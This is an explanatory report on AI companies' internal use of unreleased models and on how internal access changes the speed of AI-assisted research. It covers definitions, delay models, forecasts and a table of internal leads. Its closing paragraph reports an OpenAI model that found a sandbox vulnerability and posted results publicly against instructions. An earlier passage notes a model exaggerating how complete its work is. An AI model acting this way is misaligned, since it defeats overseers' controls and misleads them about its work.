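# Internal use of unreleased AI models and the speed of AI-assisted research

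## What unreleased models are and how companies use them

A large language model is a program that produces text and computer code. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a company sets by training. Only a few companies build the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They sell access to these models and also use them for their own work, a growing part of which is building the next model. Their staff usually have a new model before their customers do. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), this head start lasts weeks or months, which the companies spend on safety tests, evaluation and further changes. Some models never reach customers. An unreleased model is one that the company that made it can use but the public cannot, whether or not the company plans to release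 it.

### From pretraining to release

Development starts with pretraining, in which the company repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues a text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The company trains the model on examples of good answers and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The company then tests the model internally before releasing it.

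Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a recent example. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Fable and Mythos are two configurations of the same model. Its knowledge runs to June 2026 and Anthropic released it on 1 September, so at most about three months passed between its latest training data and its release.

In practice the stages overlap. Anthropic tested this model throughout post-training, and reports results for earlier versions as well as the final one. Training software saves the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint (Anthropic's word is "snapshot"). A company can run a checkpoint like any other model while the training run that produced it continues. A checkpoint's usefulness depends on when it was saved. One from the middle of pretraining is mostly useful for measuring how the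 run is going. The base model at the end of pretraining is already useful for research, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on base models as ordinary industry practice. At some point in post-training, the checkpoints start to follow instructions well enough for staff to use them for everyday coding.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that training, internal use and public deployment each carry their own safety risks. A company can switch off a public service or stop its staff from using a model, but once the weights exist, a thief can steal them. The distinction between these stages also matters for timing. Every model has a date when a usable checkpoint first exists, a date when staff start using it and, if it ships, a date when the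 public gets it. Companies announce the public release date but may not disclose the earlier two.

### Four kinds of unreleased model

The simplest case is the release candidate, a model that a company is still testing before releasing it to customers. Mythos 5.1 was one in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic reports that its staff used it extensively in their daily research and engineering before the release. This use was partly a test. Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to judge whether a model could replace its researchers, and Anthropic gives its own experience of working with Mythos 5.1 as the most important reason for concluding that the model could not.

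Another kind of unreleased model is the "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. Developers keep these versions alongside their public models, which they train to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that companies often use helpful-only versions for research and development, where a model without restrictions is more useful. The standard version of the same model may well be public already, so the existence of a helpful-only version is poor evidence of a hidden lead in ability. The helpful-only version is not necessarily the better of the two, either. When outside experts tested the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 on biology, Anthropic suspected that some of the weaknesses they found were more pronounced in it than in Mythos 5.1 itself.

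Refusals trained into a model's weights are easy to confuse with safeguards outside them. Fable 5.1, the public configuration, has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reserves for vetted users. Fable adds classifiers, programs that screen requests and can pass a flagged one to an earlier model. For content related to AI research and development, that model is Claude Opus 5. Even after a release, therefore, an outsider who asks Fable 5.1 for help with AI research may get an answer from Claude Opus 5, while Anthropic's researchers use Mythos 5.1 for the same work.

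Companies also build models that they intend to keep in-house. Anthropic says it has no plans to release two of its models, which it calls only Model 1 and Model 2. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) described a company that trains a large base model, keeps it, and sells a smaller, cheaper model trained to imitate it, a process called distillation. The large model would cost too much to serve, and rivals could use its public answers to distil it themselves. This is one participant's expectation, not evidence that any company has done so, but if it is right, a public model may be distilled from a better one that customers never see. Other in-house models are built for a company's own staff. Google's engineers have a coding assistant called Gemini for Google, which AI Frontiers' *The Hidden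 AI Frontier* (2025) describes as internal-only and trained on the company's proprietary data.

A company may later decide to release a model it never meant to ship. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it held back another model that had performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition. AI Frontiers expected that model to remain unreleased for months. Outsiders at the time had no good way to tell whether it was a research model or one being slowly prepared for release.

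Finally, staff sometimes use an early checkpoint of a model still in training. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, collects several disclosures of this from system cards. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, and more of them adopted the model over time. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 mentions internal use of a version that was not yet final. These cases make the date of first use hard to define, because the model that staff first used differs slightly from the one later released to the public. Anyone measuring the head start has to decide which checkpoint to count from. Kwon and Casper add that a model used only internally has no customers who need a stable version, so its developer can keep retraining it without ever issuing anything that looks like a release.

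The same weights can move between these groups. A checkpoint that a few engineers try out in spring may become the release candidate by summer, and the company may decide in autumn not to sell it.

### What counts as internal deployment

Researchers do not agree on what "internal deployment" means. Stix and colleagues define it as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. Kwon and Casper give nearly the same definition, but they also distinguish deployment from development, which ends when the system begins to perform tasks and produce value for the company. Pistillo points out that a model may remain exclusive to its developer for a few weeks or for its whole life.

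Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define an internally deployed model as one that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, meaning tasks that materially shape its research, development work or operational infrastructure. The definition applies whether or not customers can also use the model. They argue that the public would want to know mostly the same things in either case, such as how much autonomy the model has and who checks its work.

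Under the exclusive-access definition, a company that uses one of its public models heavily in-house is not deploying it internally, because customers have the model too. This is a problem for Kwon and Casper, whose opening example is Claude Code, a coding tool that Anthropic sells. The example does fit if the definition is applied to the system instead of the model, since no customer has Claude Code connected to Anthropic's private code and infrastructure. Stix and colleagues define a system broadly enough for this, including prompts and databases along with the weights. But on that reading almost any in-house setup is exclusive, so the definition rules out almost nothing. Charnock and colleagues count a public model if it does privileged work, but not if only the legal department uses it, to summarise contracts. Delaney and colleagues take a middle position and include a public model where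 the in-house version has enhanced capabilities, wider access or fewer safety filters.

In April 2026, Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with a few partner firms and nobody else. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos* (2026), the company feared that the public would use the model to attack software everywhere, so it gave the model only to cybersecurity firms, which were to find and repair the flaws first. Strictly speaking, exclusive access ended when the first partner logged in, though nothing changed for the Anthropic researchers who were using the model. Pistillo cites a looser definition that allows a few outside experts. That would cover evaluators such as METR's staff, who were given access to four companies' most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It would hardly cover firms that use the model for their own business.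 The privileged-task definition still applies, because Mythos Preview did research work at Anthropic both before and after the partners got access.

The privileged-task definition is better for studying the speed of research, because a public model speeds up an experiment as much as a secret one of equal ability. But it covers nearly every model a developer runs, so it cannot be used to identify what outsiders are missing. Charnock and colleagues accept this limitation and propose a separate term, "unreleased model", for a model that only its developer, or almost no one else, can use. Internal deployment can then mean using a model inside the company that developed it. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview was both internally deployed and unreleased.

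### The research that these models do

Charnock and colleagues' list of privileged tasks is a fair outline of what building a model involves: doing AI research, engineering machine-learning software, generating training data, evaluating models, doing safety research, and maintaining the systems that all of this runs on. Most of these tasks have documented cases.

The most familiar use is writing code. The models also help run experiments, which includes monitoring training runs that may last for weeks and finding out why they have gone wrong. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding model, to monitor and debug the training run for a later Codex release. Anthropic tests models on this kind of debugging by giving them the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past moment and asking them for the root cause of a fault that its engineers solved. Anthropic also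 trained Fable 5.1 partly on synthetic data from other models. Models do much of the evaluating too. They grade the answers in the debugging test and help Anthropic's staff search tens of thousands of test transcripts for signs of bad behaviour.

How much a model contributes depends on what the company lets it access and do. Kwon and Casper list privileges that customers' chatbots don't have, such as reading the company's private code, changing experimental code and launching training runs. Stix and colleagues distinguish degrees of delegation, from answering an employee's questions to taking over part of a job to working as a virtual colleague that makes its own decisions on a project. They wrote in 2025 that almost nothing was publicly known about how companies did this in practice. A little more is known now from the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, in which Anthropic wrote that it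 had come to use the model quite broadly, often with more freedom and less frequent human contact than it had given earlier models.

The models can do only part of a researcher's job. METR examined Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic published the findings. The model did best on tasks with a clear measure of success and quick feedback. In a contest to train a small language model under a tight budget, for example, it did markedly better than the public Claude models. It was below expert level on open-ended research and on arguments that require judgement. Anthropic's staff complained that it states guesses as facts and exaggerates how complete its work is. People still decide what to work on and whether to believe the results.

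A company can use a model to help build a better one, then use the better model in its research as soon as it is good enough. Outsiders mostly judge the speed of this cycle by public release dates. If every model were used internally for the same length of time before release, those dates would all lag by the same amount, and the intervals between them would still be accurate. The intervals become misleading when the length of internal use varies, or when a model is used for a great deal of research but never released. The interval that matters for research is the effective cycle time, which runs from a model's first use in research to the first research use of a model which that work improved. Companies don't need to announce when this interval starts or ends.

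## How earlier access changes the length of the research loop

Each cycle of the research loop starts when researchers begin using a new model. They take weeks or months to develop an improvement, such as a better training method, and then wait for a training run that can still include it. The cycle ends when the run has produced a checkpoint and the company has given it to the researchers. The effective cycle time is the total time these steps take. Public release is not one of them, because the loop can continue without customers.

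Internal access may let the research loop start earlier than outsiders can see, for example when staff get a model in March and the public gets it in June. It may also let the loop repeat more often than the release dates suggest. These two claims are easy to confuse, but only the second is about speed, and the first can be true without it.

Suppose that research and training together take a company six months, and that testing before release takes another three. If its researchers had to wait for the public release to use each model, a research cycle would take nine months, and the company would complete four in three years. If they use each model as soon as it works, a cycle takes six months, and the company completes six in the same period. Internal access therefore shortens the loop, but a company that has always worked this way also releases a model every six months. Outsiders can measure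 its pace accurately from release dates, with a three-month delay.

### Release intervals and changing leads

The effect of a changing head start follows from the definitions. Let u₁ and u₂ be the dates on which two successive models enter regular internal use, and r₁ and r₂ the dates of their public release. Each model's internal lead, L, is its release date minus its date of first internal use. Then

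r₂ − r₁ = (u₂ − u₁) + (L₂ − L₁)

The interval between releases equals the interval between first internal uses plus the change in internal lead. If the lead is constant, the two intervals are equal.

A company might start using one model internally on 1 January and the next on 1 July, six months apart. If it releases the first after three months and the second after one and a half, the releases come on 1 April and in mid-August, 4.5 months apart. An outsider who treats each release as one step forward will conclude that progress is a third faster than it really is, since 6 divided by 4.5 is 1.33. If the company instead releases the first after one and a half months and the second after three, the releases come in mid-February and on 1 October, 7.5 months apart, and the same progress looks a fifth slower.

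The error shrinks over a long series because each lead in the middle is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the first and last. If a company starts using a new model internally every six months for five years, and its lead falls from 3 months to 1.5 over that time, the releases span 58.5 months instead of 60, and the average pace looks less than 3 per cent too fast. Outsiders who don't know the leads can therefore estimate a trend over several years fairly safely, but they can't safely claim that the pace changed last spring, because that claim rests on two or three intervals.

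Shrinking leads can make research appear to accelerate, but only for a while, since a lead can't fall below zero unless the company gives the public a model before its own staff. Growing leads have no such limit, and they can hide a real acceleration. If the interval between first internal uses drops from six months to five, but the company tests each new model for a month longer than the last, the releases stay six months apart. Measuring the leads requires dated records of internal use.

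A constant lead in months also becomes a larger lead in ability when progress speeds up. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a score that the research group Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, puts current growth in the ECI at 15 points a year. At that rate, a company whose staff are three months ahead of the public has a lead of just under 4 points. If progress were twice as fast, the same three-month lead would be 7.5 points.

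### More turns for each release

The hidden loop can run faster than the public one if a company builds several internal models for each one it releases. For example, if it releases a model every six months but gives its researchers a better one every two months, two of every three models never reach the public, and a research improvement could in principle pass through three generations between releases. The identity still holds for the released models, but the turns of the loop between them have no release dates.

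A company that produces a new internal model every two months can still have a research cycle of six months. If work done with one model takes six months to show up in another, January's model helps to build July's, and the March and May models come from work that began before January. The company then has three overlapping six-month loops. More frequent models do shorten the time an improvement waits for the next training run. An improvement that is ready at a random moment waits three months on average if runs start every six months, and one month if they start every two.

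Using checkpoints before training ends can also add turns to the loop. An early checkpoint can write test problems, grade answers or filter data for the rest of its own post-training. The later checkpoint is then partly a product of the earlier one's work, so the company has completed a short turn of the loop within a single public model. Counting every checkpoint as a turn would exaggerate the effect, because a later checkpoint is usually better simply because training continued, even if nobody used the earlier one. An additional turn counts only if the earlier checkpoint caused some of the improvement.

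### What a new checkpoint can still change

How soon a new checkpoint speeds up research depends on which part of development it is helping with. An engineer who writes code with an older model can switch to the new one the day it becomes available, and may finish the next experiment sooner. The new checkpoint can also improve the software that serves existing models, so that the same number of chips can do more AI work.

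Post-training comes next and starts from an existing base model, so the company can repeat or change it without retraining that model. A better grader or a new set of practice tasks can go into the current round if there is time, and otherwise into the next.

Pretraining is much slower to respond. The company settles the model's architecture, its size and most of the data plan before the run starts. During the run, a new checkpoint can help engineers find faults and perhaps improve the data still to come, but they can't change the architecture without throwing away the work already done. An idea about architecture has to go into a later run whose design is still open. Researchers must first test it in small experiments, then wait for that run to start and finish, and for post-training to make the result usable.

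There is little evidence on how large these differences are. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous user dprkay (2026) expects improvements in pretraining to take longer to show up than improvements in post-training and guesses at 3 to 6 months. The reasoning is plausible, but the guess has no data behind it. The same post also attributes delay to the time researchers need to learn what a much better model is good for, and to work done by outside suppliers, such as the firms that build environments for reinforcement learning. Unless the developer gives those suppliers early access, their part of the loop still depends on public release dates.

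The parts of development that respond fastest to AI help may also have the least room to improve. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help more with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, than with problems like designing architectures. They also point out that some easily checked problems have limited room for improvement. If software already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double that.

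In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, training consists of two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that process to zero, the other process still needs as much as before, so overall efficiency only doubles. They call the result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can help with the other process too. Early access to a checkpoint could bring such a spurt forward by several months without making it any larger.

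### A simple model of delayed feedback

A small equation helps to show when the length of the delay matters. It is an illustration, and its numbers are chosen for convenience, not estimated from any company's data:

A′(t) = k · A(t − d)

Here A(t) is the ability of the best model in existence at time t, on a scale where a model with twice the ability does twice as much research. A′(t) is the rate at which that ability is rising. The delay d is the time an improvement in ability takes to produce further progress, which is roughly the effective cycle time. The constant k is the strength of the feedback, expressed as the yearly growth rate the company would have if there were no delay.

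If ability grows exponentially at a rate g, then a model from d years ago has a fraction e^(−gd) of today's ability. Research at any moment depends on that older model, so the growth rate must satisfy g = k · e^(−gd). Rearranged, this is gd · e^(gd) = kd. The Lambert W function solves equations of exactly this form. W(x) is the number w for which w · e^w = x, much as the logarithm of x is the power to which a base must be raised to give x. The solution is therefore

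g = W(kd) / d

A company whose researchers wait for public release might have a delay of six months, half of it spent on testing before release. If they start using each model at once, the delay falls to three. The gain depends on k:

| Strength of feedback, k | Growth per year, 6-month delay | Growth per year, 3-month delay | Gain | Growth per year, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 5% | 0.25 |
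| 1 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 16% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.71 | 2.27 | 33% | 4.00 |

These are continuous growth rates. The shorter delay cuts ability's doubling time from about twelve months to ten with k = 1, and from about 4.9 months to 3.7 with k = 4. Early access matters more when feedback is strong because old models then fall behind faster. A six-month-old model has 70 per cent of the best model's ability at k = 1, so replacing it with a newer one changes little, but it has only 43 per cent at k = 4.

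In this equation, cutting the delay raises the growth rate once, and growth then continues at the new rate. To keep raising the growth rate this way, the company would have to keep shortening the delay. It could do that only until no delay remained, which is the limit shown in the last column.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) develops a fuller model of the same kind, in which research also gets harder as it advances. In this model, a small improvement in research ability grows from one development cycle to the next if a ratio that Burtsev calls the recursive reproduction number is above 1, and fades if it is below 1. The numerator is the extra research productivity that the improvement still provides after evaluation, training and deployment. The denominator is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. If research doesn't get harder, Burtsev's equation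 for a small improvement has the same form as the illustration above.

The delay does not appear in this ratio, so in Burtsev's model earlier access alone can't turn a process that fades into one that amplifies itself. It can speed up amplification, because the delay limits how fast an advantage can grow. If the reproduction number is 2, a small advantage can't double in less time than one full delay, however much research a company does. Shortening the delay from six months to three would therefore cut the minimum doubling time from six months to three.

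The limit matters only when research is already moving fast. Burtsev sets the speed of his reference scenarios so that, without feedback, AI would match people across a broad range of tasks around 2050. Progress in those scenarios is so slow at first that the delay makes almost no difference. Even when his weakly self-amplifying scenario is near that threshold, his approximate formula implies that halving a six-month delay would raise the rate of amplification by only about 2 per cent.

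Burtsev also compares companies that keep their advances to themselves with an open group that shares them. He assumes a delay of 0.30 years for the closed companies and 0.50 years for the open group. The open group still reaches his marker for broad human-level ability slightly sooner, after 9.75 years instead of 10.40, because each member's improvements help the others. The two scenarios differ in several other ways, so they do not isolate the effect of the delay. They do show that companies with a shorter delay can progress more slowly than companies that share their advances.

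The equation A′(t) = k · A(t − d) leaves out many factors, including the work people do. Earlier access to a model speeds up only the part of the research that the model does. If people need a month to review its output, getting the model a month sooner may only lengthen the queue for review.

It also leaves out computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research and development computing for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. A better model may propose a good experiment three months earlier, but the company still has to find the chips to run it. Some algorithms are useful only in very large training runs, so they have to wait for more hardware, however early their inventors had access to a better model.

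Diminishing returns are missing as well. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but largely stopped finding them after a few thousand dollars of spending on a run. If that is typical, several more months with the same model may be worth less than getting the next one.

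These omissions all make the illustration overstate the benefit of early access. The equation also holds k constant, but Cunningham and colleagues think each gain in AI ability now adds more to research than a similar gain did a few years ago. If k is rising, a delay that was once harmless begins to slow research, and the illustration understates the benefit of avoiding it.

### How published forecasts treat unreleased models

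The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when the leading company will internally develop a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, and much faster. Part of the method extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR had measured this on public models, so the forecasters had to correct for better models that companies might already have in-house.

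A version of the forecast posted on the Alignment Forum, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, puts this gap between internal and external deployment at 0.25 to 6 months. Correcting for the gap only moves the forecast date earlier. In terms of the identity, this is the case of a constant lead, in which the loop starts sooner than outsiders can see but does not repeat more often. The range is wide enough that someone who believed the gap had grown from a week at one measurement to six months at the next would have to revise their estimate of the recent trend as well as the date.

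For the period after the superhuman coder, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how much AI would multiply the speed of AI research at each of several milestones, and raises the multiplier gradually between them. Such a multiplier accounts for the time needed to train new models only if the forecasters lowered their estimate to allow for it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced these calculations in December 2025, describes the research loop more explicitly. In the first stage, AI takes over coding. In the second, it catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, which is the ability to choose promising directions and to design and interpret experiments. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself. In some simulations, this last stage takes only months to produce systems far better than the best people at nearly everything.

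With progress that fast, the time needed to train a model is a large part of the total. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the forecasters acknowledge that until recently they had not counted the time required to retrain models with new algorithms. They had assumed that a better training method improved the AI researchers as soon as someone discovered it. The revised model simulates the leading company's training run, and improvements take effect only through training. This makes the simulated takeoff (the period of very fast progress after AI takes over coding) somewhat slower and the fastest takeoffs less likely.

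One of the three forecasters also suspects that real research contains other sequential steps that no simple model includes, so he sets a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations. That minimum is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it does address how long sequential steps take. This matters here because early internal access removes the wait for a public release and leaves every other step in place.

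In the same update, the forecasters estimate separately how much internal and public AI systems speed up software research. They had previously used one number for both. Estimating the speed of the loop requires this distinction because the company's researchers work with the internal systems.

Cunningham and colleagues do not distinguish between a company's internal AI models and its public ones. Their model has one level of AI capability, which affects research as soon as it exists. They look for the condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps making AI progress faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. At the core of the loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They express the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that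 follows from a 1 per cent change in another. They multiply these elasticities together, then add the effect that existing algorithms have on the discovery of new ones. Acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate from the available data that this requires each additional ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent, based on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true return may be even lower.

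Leaving out the delay barely affects this comparison, because the threshold in Burtsev's model doesn't depend on the delay either. Mixing internal and public models is a more serious problem. The fourfold estimate dates from April 2026, when Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview, but the 16-point gap is between two public models. If Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4.8, the staff's fourfold gain took more than 16 points, and the return per point was below 9 per cent. Only a large error would reverse the conclusion, because the return would reach 15 per cent only if the same gain came from about ten points.

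Cunningham and colleagues also model the wider economy, and in that version the release date does matter. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce more capable AI. A model kept in-house can speed up research, but it earns no subscription revenue in the meantime. They warn that even minor frictions in deployment would slow the growth of revenue and computing power. Waiting does less harm than it would in an ordinary business, because AI companies still fund most of their spending with investors' money, but the harm grows as they come to depend on sales. A company that holds back its best model for longer therefore gives up some future computing power in return for whatever the model adds to its research now.

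## How long models are used internally before release

Companies rarely disclose when their staff start using a new model, so outsiders mostly have to estimate how long it was used internally before release from indirect evidence, such as the date a safety institute received access or the length of a project that staff finished with the model before its launch.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 confirms that the company deploys its frontier models internally before releasing them. The length of this internal period is much harder to establish.

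### The dated cases

Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented start date for internal use. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, which cites the model's system card, an early version was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, lists research and development, model training, security and deployment safeguards among the model's internal uses.

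Regular internal use may have lasted less than six weeks, since a new model may take a week or two to become part of anyone's routine. The public had to wait longer, because only partner firms got access in April. 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Anthropic at first had no plan to release Mythos publicly and later released Fable 5, whose system card dates from June 2026. Measured to that release, Anthropic's staff were more than three months ahead of the public.

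GPT-4 is the usual historical comparison. OpenAI used it internally for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. For most later models, the earliest known date comes from outside testers. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, collects these dates from system cards and testers' reports. Miclchen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6 and only spot-checked it, so some entries may be wrong.

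For a few models, there is other evidence of how long they were used internally. Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its internal work on GPT-6 Astra, so staff must have been working with it by then. Claude Fable 5.1's knowledge runs to June 2026, which sets a maximum for its period of internal use rather than a minimum. For Fable 5.2, The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* describes an eight-day project, announced with the release, in which more than 1,000 AI agents built a working operating system. Anthropic must therefore have had the model for at least eight days before release.

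| Model | Earliest documented use | Public release | Internal lead | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 (staff) | March 2023 | About 6 months | Approximate |
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 (testers) | 13 May 2024 | About 10 weeks | Minimum |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 (testers) | 7 August 2025 | 4 weeks | Minimum |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 (testers) | 24 November 2025 | 11 days | Minimum |
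| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 (testers) | 5 February 2026 | 12 days | Minimum |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (staff) | None; partner firms from 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks to partner access | Minimum |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 (testers) | April 2026 | 1 week | Minimum |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 (staff) | From 3 September 2026 | 27 days | Minimum |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 at the earliest | 1 September 2026 | 3 months | Maximum |
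| Claude Fable 5.2 | About 1 November 2026 (staff) | 9 November 2026 | 8 days | Minimum |

None of these figures shows exactly how long a model was used internally before release. The minimum for Fable 5.2 is almost certainly far too low, because Anthropic's engineers were using an earlier version for serious work before the model had finished training. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a team of agents running that version rewrote a critical production service in another programming language. The maximum for Fable 5.1 could also be too low, since staff could have used an even earlier checkpoint that had not been trained on the June data.

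Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, is missing from the table because no start date for its internal use is available. Its lead would be of limited interest anyway. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted the new model was weaker than Mythos Preview, which its staff had been able to use for 51 days by the time Opus 4.7 was released. If they first used Opus 4.7 only a week before its release, its lead would be seven days, which would badly understate how far ahead of the public they were. A single model's lead is a good measure of a company's head start only if the company releases successively better models in the order it develops them.

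### What testers' dates and training dates can show

An outside tester's first day of access shows that a usable checkpoint existed by then, but not how long the company's staff had been using it. Anthropic's staff had snapshots of Opus 4.6 before its training ended, while the evaluation group Apollo Research received its first checkpoint twelve days before release. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with the model. These short windows show how rushed the outside testing was, but staff could have been using the model for two weeks or two months.

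The dates when testers get access can also change for reasons unrelated to internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, as miclchen notes. If every company gave testers that much time, the minimum leads in a table like this one would rise to at least four weeks, even if staff received each model no earlier than before. A reader could mistake that rise for a growing head start.

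For one model, GPT-4, outside access appears to go back at least as far as internal use. OpenAI started recruiting experts to probe it in August 2022, about seven months before launch, slightly longer than the six months usually given for internal use. But recruitment takes time, and OpenAI does not say when each expert first got access, so outside access and internal use may have started at about the same time.

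Companies rarely disclose when a model's training ended, though the date would help show how useful the model was to their research before release. If a model had a six-week internal lead and training ended before those six weeks began, staff had the finished model throughout, while the company tested it and prepared for the launch. If post-training continued until the final week, staff spent most of the period with weaker checkpoints and got less research help from them.

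The internal lead also leaves out any months between the end of pretraining and the first checkpoint that staff can use for everyday work. A company could shorten that stage of the research loop without changing the lead.

"The end of training" is ambiguous, because pretraining ends on a particular day but post-training may stop, resume and branch into several versions. Red-teamers, experts who try to provoke harmful behaviour, tested snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training and safety work, and they continued testing for more than a month after the public launch. The most useful disclosure would be the dates of the end of pretraining, the first checkpoint that staff used regularly, the final checkpoint and the release.

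### Models without a release date

The time between first internal use and release can't be calculated for several of the most capable models of 2026, because they have no release date. The best-described of these is Anthropic's Model 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed the model in a Risk Report published on 14 August, which covers the period to 15 July, so staff must have been using it for at least a month when the public learned of it.

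Anthropic describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Model 2 also scores slightly higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own capability index. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) lists writing software, generating training data and automating other engineering tasks among the model's uses. Generating training data is especially relevant to the research loop because the output can be used directly to train a later model.

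In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes a short review of Model 2 before Anthropic deployed it internally, followed by limited use in parts of the company with better controls. Much of the evidence for such a review has to come from older checkpoints, since staff have not yet worked with the new one. The date of first use is ambiguous here too, because an outsider could count from the limited trial or from the later, heavier use.

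Anthropic also reports Model 2's results on CoBench, its test of whether a model can find the root cause of problems that staff had already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8 per cent, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5, although Mythos 5 ranks above Mythos Preview on Anthropic's general index. On this measure, Anthropic's researchers had a debugging assistant 12.5 percentage points better than Mythos 5.

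The comparison with Mythos Preview is less straightforward because Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. This lowers Mythos Preview's score and removes problems that Model 2 might have failed, so the test probably favors Model 2. Anthropic did not choose the problems based on how Model 2 or Mythos 5 performed, so the gap between those two is more informative, though it comes from a single test of one skill.

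Sources differ on what Anthropic's 85 per cent reference mark means. Mowshowitz takes it as the score at which the company thinks a model could fully substitute for its research staff, while 新智元 reports it as the success rate of Anthropic's human researchers on the same test. Model 2 is about 22 points short either way, but the mark would be a measured result in 新智元's account and a judgement about how much debugging ability the whole job requires in Mowshowitz's.

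Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Model 2 is ordinary in that sense, but most exploratory versions are probably not used heavily across a company. Model 1, the other unreleased model in the report, is about as capable as the Mythos models, and Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy it widely even in-house.

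A comparable case is the OpenAI model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes it as a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had announced the disproof about two months earlier, so the model had existed for at least that long, and the company was still limiting access to it even among its own staff.

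This model also did some AI research when OpenAI tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) towards the end of training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit results publicly. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted the result publicly.

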